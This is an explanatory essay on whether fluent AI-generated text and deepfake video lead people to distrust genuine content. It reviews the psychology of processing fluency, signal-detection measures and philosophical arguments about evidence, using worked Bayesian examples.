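# Fluent AI-generated content and the loss of trust in genuine content

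## What is being claimed, and the ideas it rests on

Generative models are computer systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Their output is called synthetic media, and a deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that falsely shows a real person or event. Most public worry about deepfakes is that people will be deceived into believing in things that never happened. A second worry has emerged, that people will stop believing in things that did happen because they know they can't tell genuine content from generated content.

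This second worry usually comes as an argument in four steps.

1. Generated content has become fluent. Fluency here means how easily people take content in: polish in a text, realism and smoothness in a picture, a voice or a video.
2. Fluency used to be a cue to reliability, because careless or ignorant people mostly couldn't produce it.
3. Anyone can now have it for almost nothing, so the cue no longer works.
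4. People therefore come to doubt everything, genuine content included.

A review, *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), states nearly all of this in a few lines: generated content erodes the cues audiences use to judge credibility, audiences may come to doubt whole outlets whose reporting is mostly accurate, and the doubt can spread to unrelated work by human authors. The review presents these as assertions, not findings. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has made a similar prediction. Villpress reports that he expects people to stop assuming that content is real, start from doubt, and pay more attention to who is sharing something and why. This is milder than it first looks, because someone who starts from doubt and then checks the source has changed what they rely on but does not doubt everything.

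### What the generators can do

The easiest step to establish is that AI can now generate fluent content. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished prose used to take education and editing, and now takes almost nothing. Video has been catching up. MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai released on 24 November 2026, makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with dialogue, sound effects and music in a single pass (Faisal, *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, 2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, from the same month, makes clips of up to 15 seconds at $0.07 a second, so the longest costs about a dollar. According to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026), it matches lips to speech and, given a picture of a person, keeps the face the same across camera angles.

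AI has only recently begun to pass as human in live conversation. In one-minute video calls with Griffin, a talking avatar made by the company Tavus, 48 per cent of people took it for a real person, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier systems, according to gen-ai.news' *Nearly half of test subjects mistook Tavus' AI video avatar* (2026). Criminals had already succeeded with older tools. In January 2024, fraudsters posing as a company's finance chief on a video call persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer $25 million, according to Villpress.

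### Fluency as a cue to truth

People who say that fluency was a cue to reliability tend to treat two ideas as one, the first about how a statement feels to the reader and the second about how much effort it took to produce.

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy something feels to take in. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the easy-to-see statements true more often, although colour was irrelevant to whether they were true. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.13 (d is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations). Repeating a statement has a much larger effect, with a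 d of about 0.49 across 70 studies.

Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer, and later experiments mostly support this. For example, people find an aphorism truer when it rhymes. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists clear sound and a familiar accent among the things that make material easy to process, so the idea extends readily to generated voices and video. But a synthetic newsreader is very different from coloured text, and the effect may not transfer.

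Believing things because they go down easily sounds foolish. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it often isn't. By Bayes' theorem,

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)].

If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, the two fluency terms cancel, leaving only P(true), the share of true statements among those a person meets. The feeling of ease is then a better guide to truth than chance as long as that share is above one half. In their worked example, 90 per cent of familiar statements are true and a person accepts 60 per cent of familiar statements, so 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 per cent, of the person's judgements are correct. If every familiar statement were false, 40 per cent would be correct.

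How well ease works as a guide to truth therefore depends on how much of what people encounter is false. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If half of it were false, ease would be useless as a guide, but fake content can be true, as when a generated picture illustrates a true story. *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that disinformation makes up between 1 and 6 per cent of what the average person in the United States and Europe takes in. Those estimates date from 2022, before the present generators. Even if the true figure were several times higher, ease would remain a fair guide for most people most of the time.

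A costly signal, an idea from economics, is a sign of quality that others can believe because those who lack the quality would need too much money or effort to produce it. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to prose, arguing that an ignorant writer couldn't easily sound like an expert, so polish was an imperfect sign of expertise. Once a model supplies the polish, expert testimony and fabrication look alike. In the formula above, P(fluent | true) used to be higher than P(fluent | false), and generators have closed the gap.

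Once polish stops being a useful cue, readers have reason to ignore it, but not to believe less than the share of true statements warrants. The last step of the argument, from losing that cue to doubting everything, is therefore a prediction about how people will react rather than a logical consequence.

### Ease raises belief, knowing that ease is cheap may lower it

The early evidence on that reaction goes against the argument. If ease makes people believe more, then more fluent content should increase belief in both false and true items. Zhang and colleagues gave 81 participants polished summaries, some accurate and some fabricated. Without a label or other signal, participants gave the fabricated summaries an average rating of 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference well within chance. They couldn't tell the two apart, but this doesn't mean they were suspicious of both. *Discerning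 Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that readers of online diabetes advice made a related mistake. They relied on turns of phrase that normally mark a human writer, and the generated advice contained many of them.

Doubt has to come from somewhere else, presumably from knowing that polished content takes little effort to produce. Such knowledge seems able to partly override the feeling that fluent content is true. In an experiment by Unkelbach that Reber and Unkelbach describe, one group first saw statements they knew to be true or false, in which every easy-to-read statement was false and every hard-to-read one was true. When they then judged unfamiliar statements, they called the hard-to-read ones true more often. People trained with colour contrast also applied the lesson to repeated statements. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found the lesson harder to teach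 through repetition than through colour.

People can learn to treat ease as a warning sign. But they learned this in a laboratory where ease and falsehood always went together, which is not the case online. Reber and Unkelbach suspect that people apply such lessons only in the setting where they learned them, much as experienced readers of murder mysteries distrust the obvious suspect without distrusting obvious answers in general.

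Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, gave 1,019 people an easy or a hard task, such as naming two technology bosses or eight, before asking them to sort true claims from false. The easy task left people feeling more at ease. People who felt more at ease were more confident in their knowledge of current events, and more confident people sorted the claims more accurately. The ease came from the earlier task rather than the claims, which may be why it was associated with better judgement here but with greater readiness to believe claims elsewhere.

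### The truth default

The argument also rests on *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, in which the communication researcher Levine holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, Levine argues, the thought that a message might be false doesn't come to mind at all. Dobber and colleagues quote Levine's list of triggers, which includes a motive to deceive, a shifty manner, a story that is incoherent or clashes with known facts, and a warning from a third party.

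That last trigger connects the theory to synthetic media. Every news report about deepfakes is a third-party warning, so one could argue that these reports now push whole populations out of the default. Levine's work gives this limited support. In his first deception experiment he deliberately raised participants' suspicion, and they still leaned towards belief. He also holds that suspicion is temporary and that people return to the default. Hameleers, one of Dobber's co-authors, has suggested that constant talk of misinformation may instead lead people to a lasting presumption of deceit. But the warned participants in his experiment rated true information at 3.95 on a seven-point scale, about the midpoint, which looks more like uncertainty than disbelief. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine applies the theory to AI and raises roughly the opposite worry, that without a trigger people don't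 consider whether information is accurate and so are open to misinformation.

Levine also thinks people judge honesty badly when they rely on surface cues. If polish and realism are poor guides too, losing them as cues does less harm than the argument implies.

Street explains the same lean towards belief as an adaptive judgement that people make when they are uncertain, rather than as a default. If Street is right, people could gradually believe less as they come to think fakes are more common. This decline would need no trigger, and there would be no particular reason for it to reverse.

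When researchers ask people to judge news, the usual tendency to believe it largely disappears. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled data from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news (d = 1.12), but they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (d = 0.32). *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found a slight tendency to call online news false. Perhaps being asked "is this true?" makes people more doubtful, in which case surveys will overstate everyday doubt. Either way, lower belief in true news can't simply be attributed to AI-generated content, because some of the doubt appears whenever people answer that question.

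### Four things called distrust

In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people. Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American, CBS News reports. Someone who reacts to the video with distrust may think that it is fake, or that video in general no longer proves anything. They may stop trusting the broadcaster that showed it, or conclude that nobody will ever know who fired the missile and stop trying to find out.

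Writers on the subject use the same word for all four reactions, though a person can have any of them without the others. Disbelief of an item may be correct. Distrust of a medium is broader, and people embarrassed by a genuine recording can exploit it by calling the recording fake. What they gain is usually called the liar's dividend. Distrust of outlets is different again. When Dobber and colleagues showed 658 Dutch participants news articles about generative AI, those who read the alarming ones trusted journalism less but did not become more uncertain about what was true. Giving up may be the worst of the four, since better evidence can't correct a person who has given up. Reporterzy.info's *Deepfake blurs truth and falsehood* summarises two experiments with 1,826 participants in which people who kept failing to judge whether content was authentic lost confidence in themselves and stopped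 checking.

### Discernment and general scepticism

Even when we consider only disbelief in particular items, a fall in belief can mean two different things. Suppose a person sees 100 true and 100 false items and believes 80 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. After a warning about fakes, the person believes 65 of the true ones and 25 of the false ones.

Because of the warning, the person believes 15 fewer true items and 15 fewer false ones. Their discernment, meaning how much more often they believe true items than false ones, hasn't changed, since the gap is still 40. Their general scepticism has risen, meaning they are readier to judge any item false whether or not it is.

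Researchers often measure discernment with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime", not to be confused with Cohen's d). It rests on a model in which each item seems more or less plausible to a person, true items seem more plausible on average, and the person believes any item above a certain threshold of plausibility. Plausibility follows a bell curve for true items and another for false items, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. If a person believes 80 per cent of the true items and 40 per cent of the false ones, the threshold is 0.84 below the average for true items and 0.25 above the average for false items, so the averages are 1.09 apart. After the warning, the distances are 0.39 and 0.67, so the averages are 1.06 apart, almost the same as before, but the threshold is higher. A second statistic, c, measures the height of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold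 is midway between the averages, and a higher value means a more sceptical person. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses both statistics.

| | True items believed | False items believed | Correct judgements out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After the warning | 65 | 25 | 140 | 1.06 | +0.14 |
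| Discernment gone | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | −0.25 |

The bottom row shows what we should expect if the argument about lost cues is right. This person's judgments are no more accurate than chance, but they believe 120 items, the same number as before the warning, so a survey that measured only how much people believe would not detect the problem.

Real people vary considerably on both measures. In a study by Hubeny and colleagues, participants believed 46 per cent of true political headlines and 28 per cent of false ones. For statements about COVID-19 vaccines, the figures were 66 and 24 per cent, close to those of the invented person after the warning.

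General scepticism leaves the person's score in the table unchanged at 140 correct judgements because the table uses equal numbers of true and false items, as many experiments do. If only 5 items in every 100 are false, which is within the range that Dobber and colleagues cite, the same warning reduces the person's correct judgements from 79 in 100 to between 65 and 66, almost entirely because they reject more true items.

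## The argument that realistic fakes make genuine evidence less informative

Doubting everything is a mistake when only 5 items in every 100 are false. But several philosophers and legal scholars argue that if convincing fakes become common enough, a genuine recording is weaker evidence than it used to be, and a sensible viewer should believe it less. This strengthens the last step of the argument about lost cues, at least for recordings. Polish in a text never proved much, so readers lose little by ignoring it. But a video of an unlikely event could once take someone from near-disbelief to near-certainty, and a viewer who can no longer rely on the video goes back to near-disbelief.

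### How fakes weaken genuine videos

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He borrows his measure of information from another philosopher, Brian Skyrms. Write R for a signal, such as a video, and S for the event it shows. The signal carries information about the event if

P(R | S) > P(R | not S),

that is, if the signal is likelier to turn up when the event happened than when it didn't. The larger P(R | S) is relative to P(R | not S), the more information the signal carries.

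Fallis compares fake videos to harmless king snakes, some of which have red, yellow and black stripes much like those of venomous coral snakes. Where king snakes are rare, the stripes are a good reason to keep away. As king snakes become more common, the stripes become weaker evidence that a snake is venomous, even though coral snakes have not changed.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect on videos could be. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 rumours that a politician took a bribe are true, and that a genuine video of the bribe turns up for 60 of them. A fake video turns up for 9 of the 900 false rumours. Someone who sees a video should then put the chance that the rumour is true at 60 in 69, or 87 per cent. If faking becomes easy and fake videos turn up for 270 of the false rumours, that chance falls to 60 in 330, or 18 per cent, even though the genuine videos have not changed.

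| False rumours that come with a fake video | Chance that a rumour with a video is true | Chance that a rumour without a video is true | Most rumours out of 1,000 that a viewer can expect to judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 4% | 951 |
| 5% | 57% | 4% | 915 |
| 30% | 18% | 6% | 900 |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 900 |

In the bottom row, a video is as likely to turn up for a false rumour as for a true one, so seeing one doesn't make the rumour any more likely to be true. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes Fallis as saying that video would then be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". Well before that point, once fakes accompany more than about 7 per cent of false rumours, a rumour with a video is more likely false than true. The viewer then does best to disbelieve every rumour of this kind, with or without a video, and does no better than someone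 who never watches.

The effect of fakes also depends on how likely a rumour was to be true before any video appeared. If half of such rumours were true and 30 per cent of the false ones came with a fake video, a video would still raise the chance that a rumour was true from 50 to 67 per cent. Fakes do the most harm to evidence of surprising events, which is the evidence people most need.

It is hard to say whether the real figure is nearer 1 per cent or 30, and it depends on more than the number of fakes. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfakes online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that such videos do little to weaken a recording of a politician's speech, because only a relevant and convincing fake would do so. But a fake may not even need to exist to weaken genuine evidence. Harris imagines that a politician's opponents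 are about to release a fake video of the politician using a slur, but cancel it when a genuine video of the same thing comes out. Viewers who believe the genuine video are right, but they could very easily have believed a fake instead.

Harris thinks genuine evidence becomes less informative as fakes become more likely. He doesn't think the mere possibility of a fake is enough, since people have long been able to doctor photographs and still learn things from them. This explains why a video is weaker evidence that a politician used a slur than that the politician uttered a platitude, which hardly anyone would bother to fake. Cheap tools make fakes more likely, but somebody must still want to make them.

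*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) replies to Fallis, accepting his reasoning but denying that the threat is serious. It points out that animals fake signals all the time, yet the signals mostly remain in use. Sender and receiver often want the same thing, as people do when they take pictures for a family album or to let a flat. Some signals are physically hard to fake, others take too many resources to fake, and other animals may punish cheats. Fakers also depend on trust. If harmless striped snakes became too common, predators would stop avoiding stripes and the disguise would stop working.

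The point about cost is out of date. In 2022 a convincing deepfake still required a graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of footage, but a clip now costs about a dollar. The point about trust holds for fakers who want people to believe them, but some don't care whether anyone does. In 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fake video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov with another man, expecting that everyone would know it was fake and that it would damage Kadyrov's reputation anyway.

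### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings also matter for what people say when nobody plays a recording. Most knowledge of public life comes from other people's word, which is reasonable to rely on because people who pass on falsehoods get a reputation as liars or idiots. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" to this system because they catch falsehoods that people's good character fails to prevent.

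Recordings sometimes correct the record. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known in advance of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and within weeks he resigned. Rini thinks the more important effect is on people who merely know that a recording might exist. When Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017 and Comey gave his account of why, Trump hinted that he had tapes of their conversations. He had none, but Comey couldn't have been sure of that, so he had a strong reason to tell the truth.

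Rini fears what she calls backstop crises. For example, a politician says something offensive in a video call to a news programme, and the politician's staff claim that it was an actor wearing a generated face. Experts argue for days over lip movements and blinks, and the public splits by party. Whoever is right, everyone has now seen that people can reasonably challenge a recording, and will wonder about the next one. After enough of these crises, a recording becomes just more testimony, only as reliable as whoever supplies it. People can no longer use recordings to correct testimony, so those who speak about public events have less reason to be careful.

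This would be a more serious loss than the one in the table, because it would affect claims that never had a video attached. It is also much harder to demonstrate, because nobody can count the lies people decide not to tell. Rini suspects that people have lied less since recording became common, and supports this with well-chosen cases. She limits the claim to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

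Rini raises an obvious objection herself, which is that people still mostly take each other's word, even though Stalin's retouchers removed his fallen comrades from photographs and Photoshop later let anyone do the same. Part of her answer is that deepfakes are quick to make. When Trump's campaign manager denied grabbing a reporter's arm in 2016, the campaign said that no camera had caught it. Reporters found two videos from different angles, which settled the matter because nobody could have faked two matching videos so fast. Her most persuasive point is that photographs could become unreliable without much harm because people who doubted one asked to see the video. Rini told Axios that "we're falling down one ledge at a time", and that she couldn't see another ledge after video.

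People with little social standing would lose most if video became less trusted, because they need it more than someone whose word is already accepted, such as a police chief. Rini observes that smartphone videos of police violence have sometimes let Black Americans confront a public that would not have taken their word.

### Who gains when people doubt

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, worry more about people who would exploit the doubt. They expect deepfakes to erode trust in courts, elections, police forces and the press, especially where people are already suspicious. A newsroom that can't quickly authenticate a video may withhold it, so that genuine evidence never reaches the public.

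Chesney and Citron also coined the phrase "liar's dividend". They think the dividend grows as campaigns to educate the public about deepfakes succeed, because people who know about fakes are more willing to believe that a real recording is fake. They argue that if people can't establish the facts, power passes to those whose opinions are most prominent, which suits authoritarian governments.

The viewer in the table discounts every video of the same kind equally. Chesney and Citron instead expect people to use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse to reject videos they dislike, while still believing the ones that please them. If Chesney and Citron are right, the main result will be more disagreement about the same videos, and average belief might hardly change.

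The evidence from real cases is mixed. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months, and some opponents called it a deepfake. The video was probably genuine, but Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. The same year, a reporter released a recording of the Japanese official Junichi Fukuda harassing her. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his voice through his own body. Few people believed him, and he soon resigned. Political scientists have since run experiments on whether such denials work.

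### From doubt to indifference

Aviv Ovadya, a technologist then at the University of Michigan, asked in 2018 whether it is worse for a civilisation if nobody believes anything or if everybody believes lies. Ovadya (2018), in *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, warned of an "infopocalypse", a collapse of the means societies use to sort true claims from false. Warzel (2018), in *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis*, also applied the term "reality apathy" to Ovadya's forecast, meaning that people stop trying to find out what is true.

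Renee Hobbs, a professor of communication studies at the University of Rhode Island, made a similar prediction to NBC News in January 2026, when fakes were circulating about a fatal shooting by an American immigration officer. Slashdot's *AI Is Intensifying a 'Collapse' of Trust Online, Experts Say* quotes her describing disengagement as "a logical response" to constant doubt and a way of coping with it. She thinks the greater danger is that people lose the motivation to look for the truth at all.

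"Logical" seems right given the table, because when fakes accompany 30 per cent of false rumours, watching the videos doesn't improve a person's verdicts, so there is little reason to watch. Even people who could tell real from fake may not bother. Harris gives the example of someone who is confident they can separate genuine from fraudulent science but thinks it would take too much work.

What people do after giving up is less clear. Rini compares giving up to learned helplessness, in which animals stop trying to escape because nothing they did ever worked. She expects people to fall back on whatever suits their view of the world, and notes that authoritarian governments already flood the public with contradictory stories to bring this about. According to Cavedon-Taylor's summary in *Deepfakes*, Taylor Matthews thinks people may acquire a lasting habit of distrust, which he calls intellectual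 cynicism. But someone who gave up only because watching was useless would have a reason to start watching again once it became useful.

These claims are expert opinion. They fit the two experiments in which people who repeatedly failed to judge authenticity stopped checking, but giving up during an experiment is very different from giving up on the news. Jeff Hancock, director of the Stanford Social Media Lab, who also spoke to NBC News, expects AI to undermine people's default trust "at least in the short term", which leaves open the possibility that trust will recover.

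### The same argument for writing

Video was good evidence because it was easy to film an event and hard to fake one. Similarly, good writing was a sign of a capable writer because less capable writers found it harder to produce. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973 for job applicants who use education to show employers that they are able.

Suppose that a carefully tailored application letter takes an able applicant one hour to write and a weak applicant four. Employers favour applicants who send one, and this advantage is worth two hours' work to either applicant. An able applicant therefore gains an hour by writing a letter, while a weak one would lose two, so only able applicants send them. If half the applicants are able, a letter raises the employer's confidence that its sender is able from 50 to 100 per cent. Once an AI model can write such letters with no work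 from the applicant, everyone gains the equivalent of two hours by sending one. Everyone therefore does, and receiving a letter leaves the employer's confidence at 50 per cent.

A tool can make a signal uninformative even if faking it still takes some effort. If a tool made everybody four times faster, the able writer would need 15 minutes and the weak writer an hour. The weak writer would still need four times as long, but the letter is worth two hours, so both would write. A signal works as long as faking it takes more effort or resources than the result is worth, however little an honest signal requires. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* gives an example from biology. Some animals colour themselves with pigments that their immune systems also need, so only healthy ones can spare the pigment.

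In the model, the employer becomes worse at telling able applicants from weak ones but no more sceptical of applicants in general. Before, the employer was certain which half of the applicants were able. Now the employer thinks each has an even chance of being able, which means thinking less of able applicants and more of weak ones, but average belief is the same. Likewise, a viewer of the bribery rumours who reasons correctly should expect 100 of the 1,000 to be true in every row of the table. Fallis's argument does justify less belief in genuine videos, but not less belief overall. Hiring records now make it possible to check whether employers behave like the one in the model.

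### What the argument has to assume

For the argument to work as its holders intend, four things must be true.

1. People can't tell generated content from genuine content.
2. They know that they can't.
3. They judge an item by its content and not by who supplies it.
4. No new cue replaces the one they have lost.

Fakes do little harm if people can tell them from genuine videos, and even partial skill helps a lot. A viewer who recognises nine fakes out of ten, and never mistakes a genuine video for one, is left with 27 convincing fakes instead of 270. The chance that a rumour with a convincing video is true then rises from 18 to 69 per cent. Skill varies, and Harris points out that king snakes make stripes weaker evidence of a coral snake for a novice but not for a snake specialist.

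People who can't tell fakes from genuine videos, and don't know that they can't, will be deceived instead of doubtful. A viewer who assumes that 1 per cent of false rumours come with a fake video, when the actual figure is 30 per cent, will be 87 per cent confident in videos that deserve only 18 per cent confidence. Someone who assumes 30 per cent when the actual figure is 1 per cent will dismiss videos that are usually genuine. People's doubts depend on how common they *think* fakes are, which may have little to do with the actual rate. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that this loss of trust is itself damaging, because it weakens the justification that videos give for believing anything.

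The assumption about sources has some philosophical support. Cavedon-Taylor quotes Richard Moran's observation that a photograph keeps its value as evidence when we learn that the photographer isn't offering it as a true record. A spoken claim loses its value if the speaker isn't sincerely asserting it. On this view, recordings were special because people could accept them without trusting anyone. Courts, however, have never treated pictures quite this way. Cheng (2026) regards legal proof as largely a matter of trust, and argues that the compromises courts made when photographs troubled judges a century ago offer a ready framework for deepfakes.

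The last assumption is the hardest to judge in advance. In 2019 Axios suggested relying next on 3D video, since it was still difficult and expensive to counterfeit. But any cue that works only because it is expensive to fake will fail when faking it becomes cheap, as happened with video. Ovadya proposed technical systems to certify that a video was captured at a particular time and place, so that viewers wouldn't have to rely on how it looks.

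## The replies that trust depends on sources and that alarm causes the doubt

The argument about lost cues assumes that people judge a recording or a text by its content. Some critics reply that people have mostly judged by who vouches for it, so fluent fakes undermine their judgment less than they seem to. Others accept that people are growing more doubtful, but blame the warnings about fakes more than the fakes. Neither reply depends on the other, though some writers hold both.

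### Recordings have always depended on people

Rini thinks that watching a video used to be like seeing the event, and that deepfakes will make it more like being told about it. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, answers that viewers were always relying on other people. He borrows from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's work on instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer isn't trusting anyone in particular, but the reading is worth believing only if people design, make and maintain thermometers properly. Likewise, a video is worth believing only if the people who film, edit and publish videos follow certain rules and punish those who don't. Another philosopher, Dominic Lopes, uses the same reasoning to explain why digital cameras didn't ruin photography. Doctoring a picture became easy, but newsrooms still punished it.

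On this view, deceptive deepfakes break the rules for making and sharing videos, as people already did by editing footage misleadingly, changing its speed or passing off old clips as new. Deepfakes make videos less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote also doubts that society needs recordings to check what people say, because different people's accounts can be checked against each other.

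Part of his evidence is historical. After the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert staged its atrocities with actors, pasted in the heads of real Communards and sold the results as genuine. Newspapers began printing photographs in the 1880s and routinely retouched them, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". In a shorter version of the argument, Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), he suggests that the American illustrated papers of that time are the best model we have of a world full of deepfakes. If the fears about deepfakes are right, their readers should have become sceptical of news photographs in general. Instead, according to the historian Andie Tucher, press photographers argued about what was acceptable, turned "fake" into a term of abuse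 and built a profession that disapproved of faking.

This is good evidence that photographers reformed, but it doesn't show whether readers in 1895 believed the pictures. The reform was also slow, since the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite pictures of scandals in the 1920s and 1930s. A difference of degree can also be very large, like the fall from 87 to 18 per cent in the bribery example.

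### What a careful outlet adds

*Video on demand* (Harris, 2021) argues that viewers' trust in a video depends on its source. They may doubt a realistic clip from a dubious source and believe weak footage from one they trust. This limits what fakers can achieve, because once everyone can make a realistic video, one with no trustworthy source behind it persuades few people. Harris concedes that viewers who disbelieve a clip may still associate the person in it with what it showed.

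Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, compares viewers to Descartes, who feared that all his experiences might be a dream and argued that God guaranteed they weren't. A reliable broadcaster can guarantee that a video is accurate, though nothing in the video itself can. In 1969, much of humanity learned from television that a man had walked on the Moon, and hardly anyone could have checked the footage.

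The bribery example shows how much difference a source can make, even when fakes remain just as common and convincing. In the case with 60 genuine videos and 270 fakes, a rumour with a video has an 18 per cent chance of being true. If a viewer watches only an outlet that checks its videos, the result changes. Suppose the outlet shows all 60 genuine videos but shows a fake for only 2 per cent of the 900 false rumours, which is 18 of them. A rumour with a video from this outlet then has a 60 in 78 chance of being true, or 77 per cent. A viewer who believes only these rumours judges 942 of the 1,000 correctly, compared with 900 for someone who disbelieves every rumour.

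To achieve this, the outlet has to catch 252 of the 270 fakes without rejecting any genuine videos. Somebody therefore still has to tell fakes from genuine recordings, but that job now falls to a newsroom, which can phone the person who filmed the event, ask for the original file and send a reporter to the place shown.

### Demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown because a lack of supply never limited misinformation's reach. False stories were already easy to make and find, yet the average internet user consumed very few. A small, very active group consumed most of them, and sought them out because they distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan. People's attention is also limited, so producing more misinformation doesn't mean they will see more of it.

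Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar argument about quality. Photoshop has long let people make convincing false pictures, but many just put a false caption on a real photograph, which is good enough for an audience that wants the story to be true. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, agrees that technical quality isn't necessarily what makes visual misinformation believable. Reliable publishers can use the new tools too. By one estimate they cite, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for misinformation to overtake it. The estimate assumes that misinformation makes up between 1 and 5 per cent of what people see, so they see roughly 20 to 100 times as much reliable content.

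Most of this is about people being misled, but people can doubt genuine content without ever having believed a political lie. Their doubt depends on how much synthetic media they see, including the harmless kind, for which there is plenty of demand. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 91,452 misleading posts on X, in which the AI-generated posts were more likely than the rest to be entertainment. Someone who falls for a fake animal video learns that convincing video can be fake, just as someone who falls for a fake speech does.

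### When the source doesn't help

Trusting sources works only if people can tell who the source is. In July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent people to promote a bitcoin scam. Harris discusses this case and replies that breaking into a trusted channel is still harder than making a fake, and that better security could make it even harder.

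But a forger doesn't need the real channel if viewers will accept a copy. Suppose that impostors put the careful outlet's logo on fakes about another 90 false rumours. A rumour whose video carries the logo then has a 36 per cent chance of being true, down from 77. In the Hong Kong video-call fraud, the employee judged by the source, which the fraudsters had faked. The case is a clear counterexample to Simon and Altay's claim that generative AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy.

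Viewers also have to trust the source. Harris accepts that people can withhold trust, misplace it or exploit it, and notes that conspiracy theories about the Moon landing appeared quickly even though trusted broadcasters had shown it. A viewer who assumes that the careful outlet airs fakes as freely as other outlets do is back at 18 per cent, however good its checks are. Simon and Altay point out that people still turn to mainstream media despite trusting them little. But using an outlet doesn't mean believing it. Campante, Durante and colleagues found in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* that readers of a German newspaper came to trust news less but visited the newspaper's site more.

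Much of what people see comes from strangers. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* describes a fake war clip that hundreds of X accounts shared and that fooled an ambassador. Newsrooms depend on strangers too, because bystanders film most sudden events. Rini's examples of police violence are the hardest cases for the reply that trust depends on sources. If the people who film it now need an outlet to vouch for their footage, phone video has lost much of its value to them.

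Some evidence also suggests that readers don't always use what they know about a source. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced readers' reasoning regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. This is a weak test of the reply that trust depends on sources, because "a human" doesn't identify a source with a reputation.

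### How warnings could cause the doubt

If most people rarely see deceptive fakes, their doubt may come from what they hear about fakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that excessive warnings can reduce trust in accurate news, and Harris worries that predictions of an epistemic apocalypse could become self-fulfilling.

Public concern does seem out of proportion to how common AI fakes are. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were worried about the use of AI to create fake content. Yet during the 2024 elections, less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms was AI-generated, and of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. Tulin and colleagues also observe that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about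 it is relatively high. In an American survey, people who followed more news about AI worried more about its role in election misinformation, although their worry may have led them to follow the news.

Levine's truth-default theory offers a mechanism, because different triggers of suspicion have different effects. A story that contradicts something the listener knows makes the listener suspicious of that story. False stories contradict known facts more often than true ones do, so this kind of suspicion improves discernment. A news report that AI can now fake anyone's voice also triggers suspicion, but it doesn't indicate which recordings are fake. Listeners therefore become more suspicious of genuine and fake recordings alike, and their discernment doesn't improve.

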